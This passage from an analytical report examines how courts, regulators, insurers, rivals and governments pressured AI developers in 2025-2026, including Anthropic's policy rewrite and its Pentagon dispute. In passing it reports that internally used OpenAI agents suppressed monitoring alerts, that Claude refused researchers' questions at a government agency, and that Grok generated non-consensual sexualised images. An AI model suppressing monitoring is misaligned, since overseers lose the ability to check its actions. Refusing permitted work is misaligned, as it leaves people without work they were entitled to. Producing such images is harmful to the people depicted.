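| 12 | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opens a formal investigation | |
| 14 | California's attorney general opens an investigation | X says Grok will no longer edit photographs of real people into revealing clothing |
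| 26 | The European Commission opens a formal investigation | |

Limiting the tool to subscribers did not stop the abuse, and it let X charge for the service that had caused it. The broader restriction came only after two countries had blocked Grok and a regulator that can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue had opened a case. California made its announcement the same day, probably too late to have caused the restriction.

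Musk's voting control did not protect him from a block, which cut off users at once and lasted until the government was satisfied. Malaysia restored access later in January after X promised safeguards. These changed daily practice, but less than X had announced. Reuters reporters who tested Grok afterwards still got sexualised images of people, even after telling it that those people did not consent.

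### The inquiries of autumn 2026

The FTC started investigating AI developers in the summer of 2026. NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs* reports that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so the incident cannot have prompted the inquiry, though it may have widened it. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the agency confirmed the investigation on September 30.

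On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It also wanted marketing material and planned to question top executives, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The marketing material matters because the FTC, like the states, can act against a company that deceives consumers about safety. As of early December, the agency does not appear to have announced any findings.

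The inquiry could also burden the groups that evaluate developers. NDTV Profit reports that the FTC expected to look at METR, one such evaluator, too. If an evaluator has to spend months answering official demands, it has less time to test models, and other groups may hesitate to take on the work.

A Senate inquiry into the break-in, which began in September, can call witnesses and embarrass a company but cannot fine it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went further on November 16, when he asked a court to declare OpenAI a public nuisance, order it to change its practices and make it give up profits from risky conduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). His suit is the most direct attempt so far to use a court to change how a developer trains and tests its most capable models. OpenAI replied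 that every major AI developer had identified the same problem and that Bonta was singling it out.

Bonta's complaint relies partly on OpenAI's own publications. It cites the company's report that agents used internally had suppressed monitoring alerts, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. The eight states had also cited OpenAI's admissions about Hugging Face, along with warnings from whistleblowers. Outside investigators and employees thus supply courts with evidence that a plaintiff could otherwise get only after months of litigation. But the use of disclosures in court also gives developers' lawyers another reason to advise against making them.

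### Insurance

Insurers could charge careless developers higher premiums for these risks, but so far the clearer trend has been to limit cover. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them offer policies that excluded AI-related claims. From January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for many American insurers, offered optional exclusions for generative AI.

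An insurance exclusion applies to careful and careless companies alike, so it does not reward good safety practice, but it does leave each company to pay its own losses. The Financial Times had reported a month earlier that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though some people familiar with the policy thought the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would cover only about 15% of what Oregon alone is seeking. If managers know the company must pay the rest, they have more reason to prevent the harm, but nobody outside the company does the checking that an insurer might do before setting a price.

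### Speed and durability

Meta removed its rule on romantic conversations within days of a reporter's question. Garcia waited about a year for Character.AI to announce its ban and about 15 months for a settlement. Regulators can be almost as fast as the press when they can block a product, as Indonesia and Malaysia did, but fines and court orders usually take much longer.

A company can wait out bad headlines but not a lawsuit. A court sets deadlines and can make managers hand over documents or testify. If the company loses, it must obey the court's order even after press coverage ends. FTC orders usually last 20 years. Google could drop its pledge on weapons when it chose to, but a company under a court order must ask the court to change the order.

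Private settlements give much less protection, because the public can't tell whether a company has broken secret terms. Elections can also replace the officials who brought a case, and a bankrupt company may pass its product to new owners who made none of its promises.

The slow pace of courts is a particular problem with AI. Developers released several generations of models between Garcia's suit and the settlement. By the time a judge orders better parental alerts for a chatbot, teenagers may be using AI agents, which act for them without much conversation to monitor. An order that requires regular outside tests of whatever the company offers minors would stay useful longer than one that lists particular features.

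## Counter-pressure, and how companies absorb criticism

Courts and regulators mostly push AI developers to take more care. Rivals, investors and some governments apply counter-pressure, pushing them to move faster or take less care. In the last week of February 2026, Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause training, citing competition. It also refused a Pentagon demand to lift limits on the military's use of its models.

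### The pledge to pause

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which applied until that week, Anthropic publicly promised not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. The policy matched each dangerous capability with a set of safeguards. For example, once a model could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to meet a standard called ASL-3, which covered misuse of the model and theft of its weights.

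If a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, and that security was not ready, Anthropic would pause training until it was. For a model already in use, the company would first try temporary measures, such as blocking certain answers. It would withdraw the model if those failed, but expected this to be rare.

The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24. It distinguishes between safeguards that Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its rivals do and safeguards that it recommends to the whole industry but won't promise to adopt alone.

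| | May 2025 policy | February 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Pause training if the required security is not ready | Delay a highly capable model only under certain conditions, which depend on competitors |
| Future safeguards | Requirements that the company must meet before it trains or deploys a model that needs them | Public goals, against which the company grades itself |
| Reports | Reports on models that need full testing | A report on overall risk every three to six months |
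| Outside review | The company asks experts for comments | Compulsory if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information |

Anthropic defines a highly capable model mainly as one that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. It promises to delay such a model if it has a clear lead over everyone else. It also promises a delay if all the competitors that have such a model, or soon will, can show that they have the risks under control and Anthropic can't yet match them. Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless competitor, which is when managers would be most tempted to cut corners.

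In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) explained why it had given up the old approach. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not prove they were dangerous. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. The federal government had also done little about AI safety. Finally, Anthropic doubted that a company could meet the highest standards alone, citing a report by the research organisation RAND that described the strongest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

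Anthropic's central argument was about competition. It wrote that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, as telling Time that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

Critics disagreed about how much Anthropic had given up. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" in favour of arguments that it judged reasonable itself. Chris Painter of METR told Time that he liked the plan for public risk reports but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows too gradually for any single moment to set off an alarm.

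Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Some critics had said much the same. One contributor to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, had complained that the policy never strictly required a pause and that Anthropic presented it misleadingly.

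If Karnofsky is right, Anthropic gave up less than the headlines suggested. But *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, also describes the old policy as a commitment to pause. Employees and reporters can hold managers to a promise that most readers understand as firm, even if its terms let the company change it. Under the new policy, a manager who decides against a pause has to explain the decision but usually breaks no promise.

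### The Pentagon's demands

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two later fell out over how the military could use Anthropic's model, Claude. According to Thubron's *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*, the company wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose.

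On February 24, Axios reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had given Dario Amodei until that Friday to agree. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon could cancel the contract, declare the company a supply chain risk, or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the president order companies to prioritize certain defence contracts. Amodei refused, and Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which the Pentagon made official in early March. Contractors must now certify that they don't use Claude in their work for the military. Anthropic is reportedly the first American company to receive this label, which the government has usually reserved for suppliers linked to foreign adversaries.

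The Pentagon relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. Anthropic won in California in August. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had wanted to "make a public example" of the company for criticising it, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic lost the other case on September 25, when the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon.

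The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because they apply different laws. The law in the California case requires a bad motive, and both courts accepted that Anthropic had none, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. The Washington majority held that the law in its case requires only a reasonable fear that the product will be unreliable. As evidence, the government said that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation because the operation would break its terms of use. The majority wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought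 the law was not meant for a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions.

In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision would expose American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed pro-government panels in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided by early December, so the Pentagon can still exclude Claude, while other federal agencies may use it.

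Outside pressure failed here, even though it came from the Pentagon, one of the most powerful customers in the world. Anthropic could afford to refuse because it had just raised $30 billion, 150 times the value of the contract. Giving way would also have damaged its reputation for caution. The refusal kept Anthropic's product out of uses the company objected to, but the Pentagon signed with OpenAI within hours.

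### Two decisions in one week

Engadget linked the new policy to the ultimatum and noted that neither Anthropic's announcement nor Kaplan's interview mentioned the Pentagon. There are good reasons to doubt a direct connection, despite the striking timing.

Above all, the rewrite gave the Pentagon nothing it had asked for. The Pentagon disputed limits on what customers could do with Claude, and Anthropic kept those limits. The policy it changed, the Responsible Scaling Policy, covers catastrophic risks from the models themselves. Anthropic also published a detailed set of safety goals and its first risk report with the new policy, and it can hardly have prepared all this in the few days of the ultimatum.

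An indirect link is more plausible. Anthropic listed an "anti-regulatory political climate" among its reasons for the rewrite, and the Pentagon's hostility was part of that climate. No internal document has emerged showing how much it mattered.

### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI had prepared for the same problem ten months earlier. In a new version of its Preparedness Framework, published on April 15, 2025, it wrote that it might adjust its own requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said that the "race to the bottom" was speeding up. The commentator Gary Marcus thought the clause showed that none of OpenAI's safety promises were firm. Other specialists praised the update for defining risks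 more clearly. Even Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad the company had updated the document at all, though he accused it of quietly reducing its commitments.

OpenAI said that before relaxing a requirement, it would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI would do these checks itself, and the clause let it decide which safeguards counted as comparable.

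The clause may change, because OpenAI told Axios in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. That month OpenAI also paused some work while Anthropic was publicly rejecting a pause, which is the opposite of what the clause allows. A company can therefore slow down for at least two weeks without waiting for its rivals.

### Why one company finds it hard to concede alone

In the manager's calculation, competition raises C, the cost of conceding. In the earlier example, conceding would avoid $40 million in expected damage, far less than the $500 million cost of delaying a launch. Suppose $470 million of that cost came from losing customers to rivals during the delay. If all developers had to delay for the same period, these customers would have no better product to switch to, and the cost would fall to $30 million. The managers should then agree to the delay, provided they expected further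 demands to cost less than $10 million.

A rival's lead makes the problem worse, since customers and researchers have more reason to leave a company that is already behind. Managers who think the rival is reckless will also see the delay as bad for safety. They might therefore reject a demand aimed at their company but support the same demand aimed at the whole industry. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the employees' July letter within hours, and Altman offered to slow down if rivals did the same.

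Supporting an industry-wide rule requires a company to change almost nothing until someone can enforce it. Managers may even support one because they expect it to fail. Campaigners who target the whole industry will probably find it easier to get companies to agree but harder to get results, because they have to persuade legislators as well as managers.

### Promises about things outsiders can't see

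Companies can also respond to criticism in ways that reduce the pressure without meeting the demand. One of these is symbolic compliance.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to that share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI dissolved the team that month, after both its leaders had left.

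OpenAI said it was spreading the work across its research groups. Altman acknowledged that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. The four years had not run out, so OpenAI could in theory have provided the rest later. It may also have made the promise sincerely. But reporters and campaigners had no way to check the team's computing budget, and the public learned about the shortfall only because insiders talked.

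### Terms that a company can rewrite

Developers can also keep a promise by changing what it requires. Anthropic revised its policy on May 14, 2025, the month it first applied its ASL-3 safeguards. The only insiders the old version excluded were those it called "highly sophisticated" and whom a foreign state had compromised. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic no longer had to protect its model weights against some of its own employees to meet the standard.

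Anthropic argued that the standard had never needed to cover these people. It wrote that the main danger at that level was many users getting round a model's safeguards, which was more likely than an employee stealing the weights. This may be correct, but the timing is suspicious, and an outsider can't tell whether the company changed its mind because of the evidence or because it was about to miss its own target. thezvi lists the habit of changing requirements "when inconvenient" among the old policy's failings.

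Rewriting can also strengthen a policy. According to the change log on its website, Anthropic (2026) clarified two passages on April 2 that readers had found unclear, and confirmed that it may pause whenever it thinks it should. On April 29 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the right to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. The trust can now prevent managers from choosing a lenient reviewer, but the chief executive still helps propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

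### Subpoenas to critics

OpenAI used the courts against some of its critics in 2025. As part of its defence against Elon Musk's lawsuit, it sent subpoenas, legal demands for documents, to nonprofits that had opposed its restructuring. In October, NBC News reported that at least seven had received them. One was The Midas Project, whose director discusses the demand in Future of Life Institute's *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics (with Tyler Johnston)*. Another was Encode, whose general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena that also asked for his private messages about SB 53, the California safety law that Encode was supporting.

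Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that such demands were normal in a lawsuit. He argued that OpenAI was entitled to ask whether Musk was funding Encode because Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side. Both groups denied that Musk was funding them. OpenAI had a real reason to look for links to Musk, but that reason is less convincing for its demand for messages about SB 53, which had little to do with his lawsuit.

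A subpoena can hurt a small organisation even if it leads to no findings, because lawyers are expensive and donors may want their names kept private. Some groups may have softened their criticism without telling anyone. The two that complained publicly kept up their criticism, and Encode went on to help organise the July 2026 letter. The subpoenas also gave both groups a story that reporters wanted to tell. The tactic drew criticism inside OpenAI too, where Joshua Achiam, then head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the affair did not seem great.

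### Political spending

A developer that expects its critics to win over legislators can try to influence who gets elected. In August 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported the launch of Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave in a personal capacity. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. The group argues that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies and help China, and that the United States needs a single national framework.

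In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic said groups opposing such safeguards had far more money. AI companies and their leaders therefore fund both sides, though the side that wants fewer rules started with several times as much money.

For a manager deciding whether to refuse a demand, political donations lower the chance that refusing will lead to a costly law. They can work even when the critics are right, because they do not depend on answering the criticism. The size of the donations does not show whether they changed any votes, because candidates lose for many reasons and some groups give to candidates who were going to win anyway.

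### Writing the rules

A company can also answer demands for regulation by proposing its own. The weak points of Anthropic's draft bill are one example, and the choice of auditors is another. In September 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let in outside evaluators, but neither asked for more oversight from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that already tests their models. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the Center, makes this point in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times. He says the companies would set the terms and choose who grades them. Stosz now works at Transluce, one of the organisations that OpenAI later chose.

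Rules can also favour large companies simply because compliance has fixed costs. An audit costing $20 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue at a developer with $20 billion in revenue, and 20% at one with $100 million. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens, and Amodei's November principles would have government bodies, or evaluators they authorise, do the testing. If Anthropic keeps to both positions when Congress drafts a law, it will be harder to accuse the company of seeking rules that serve itself than it was in September.

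### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Some critics think the companies' warnings about AI are a way to deflect pressure. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that calls for caution seemed meant to win over investors before the companies went public, and that the largest developers could use safety to shut out smaller competitors. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected that talk of human extinction distracts from existing harms, such as military systems that kill people. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, fears extinction but suspects that the companies' talk uses up the political will to prevent it.

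Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, starting long before its listing. OpenAI pointed to its recent pause in training its most advanced models.

Neither the charge nor these replies settle the matter. A warning can be both true and good for business. Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares and made much the same warning, so the danger does not depend on the executives' motives. Rolfes's account also leaves out that investors who believed the warnings might expect strict laws and long delays.

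Actions that hurt a company's own interests are better evidence of its sincerity. Anthropic lost its Pentagon business to keep its limits, but it gave up its pledge to pause when keeping it might have hurt the company far more. OpenAI's pauses slowed its work, though they came after its agents had misbehaved. The most convincing sign would be support for a rule that hurt the company more than its rivals, and neither company has offered a clear example.

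### The White House accord as a test

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and appoint an independent committee of directors to oversee the rest.

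Because all the largest American developers signed the accord, none can easily claim that complying would put it behind the others. That solves part of the problem that Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping the pledge. But the accord does not bind foreign developers, and the signatories promised only to set up controls, without saying how safe a model must be before they release it.

The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it directly. Trump called it self-policing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government did not appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method. The directors on each committee can hold managers to account only as far as the people who elect them allow, and at SpaceX, which owns xAI, that mostly means Musk. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's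 *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), but set no date for doing so.

The accord may be enforceable indirectly. If a company falsely told customers that it was following the accord, the FTC or a state attorney general could accuse it of deception, much as the eight states did when they sued OpenAI over its safety claims. Investors in a listed company could bring a similar claim. In either case, someone would have to find out what the company had really done.

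OpenAI cited the accord in making agreements with four outside assessors, the clearest result before December. In early December, officials met company representatives and announced target dates, which Reuters lists in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will set up controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

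Outsiders will be able to check some of this, such as whether a company has named an auditor. The targets do not include publishing the auditors' findings, so a company could meet every date without changing how its engineers work. A company that missed a date would face no fine, only questions from reporters and from an administration that has so far opposed binding rules.
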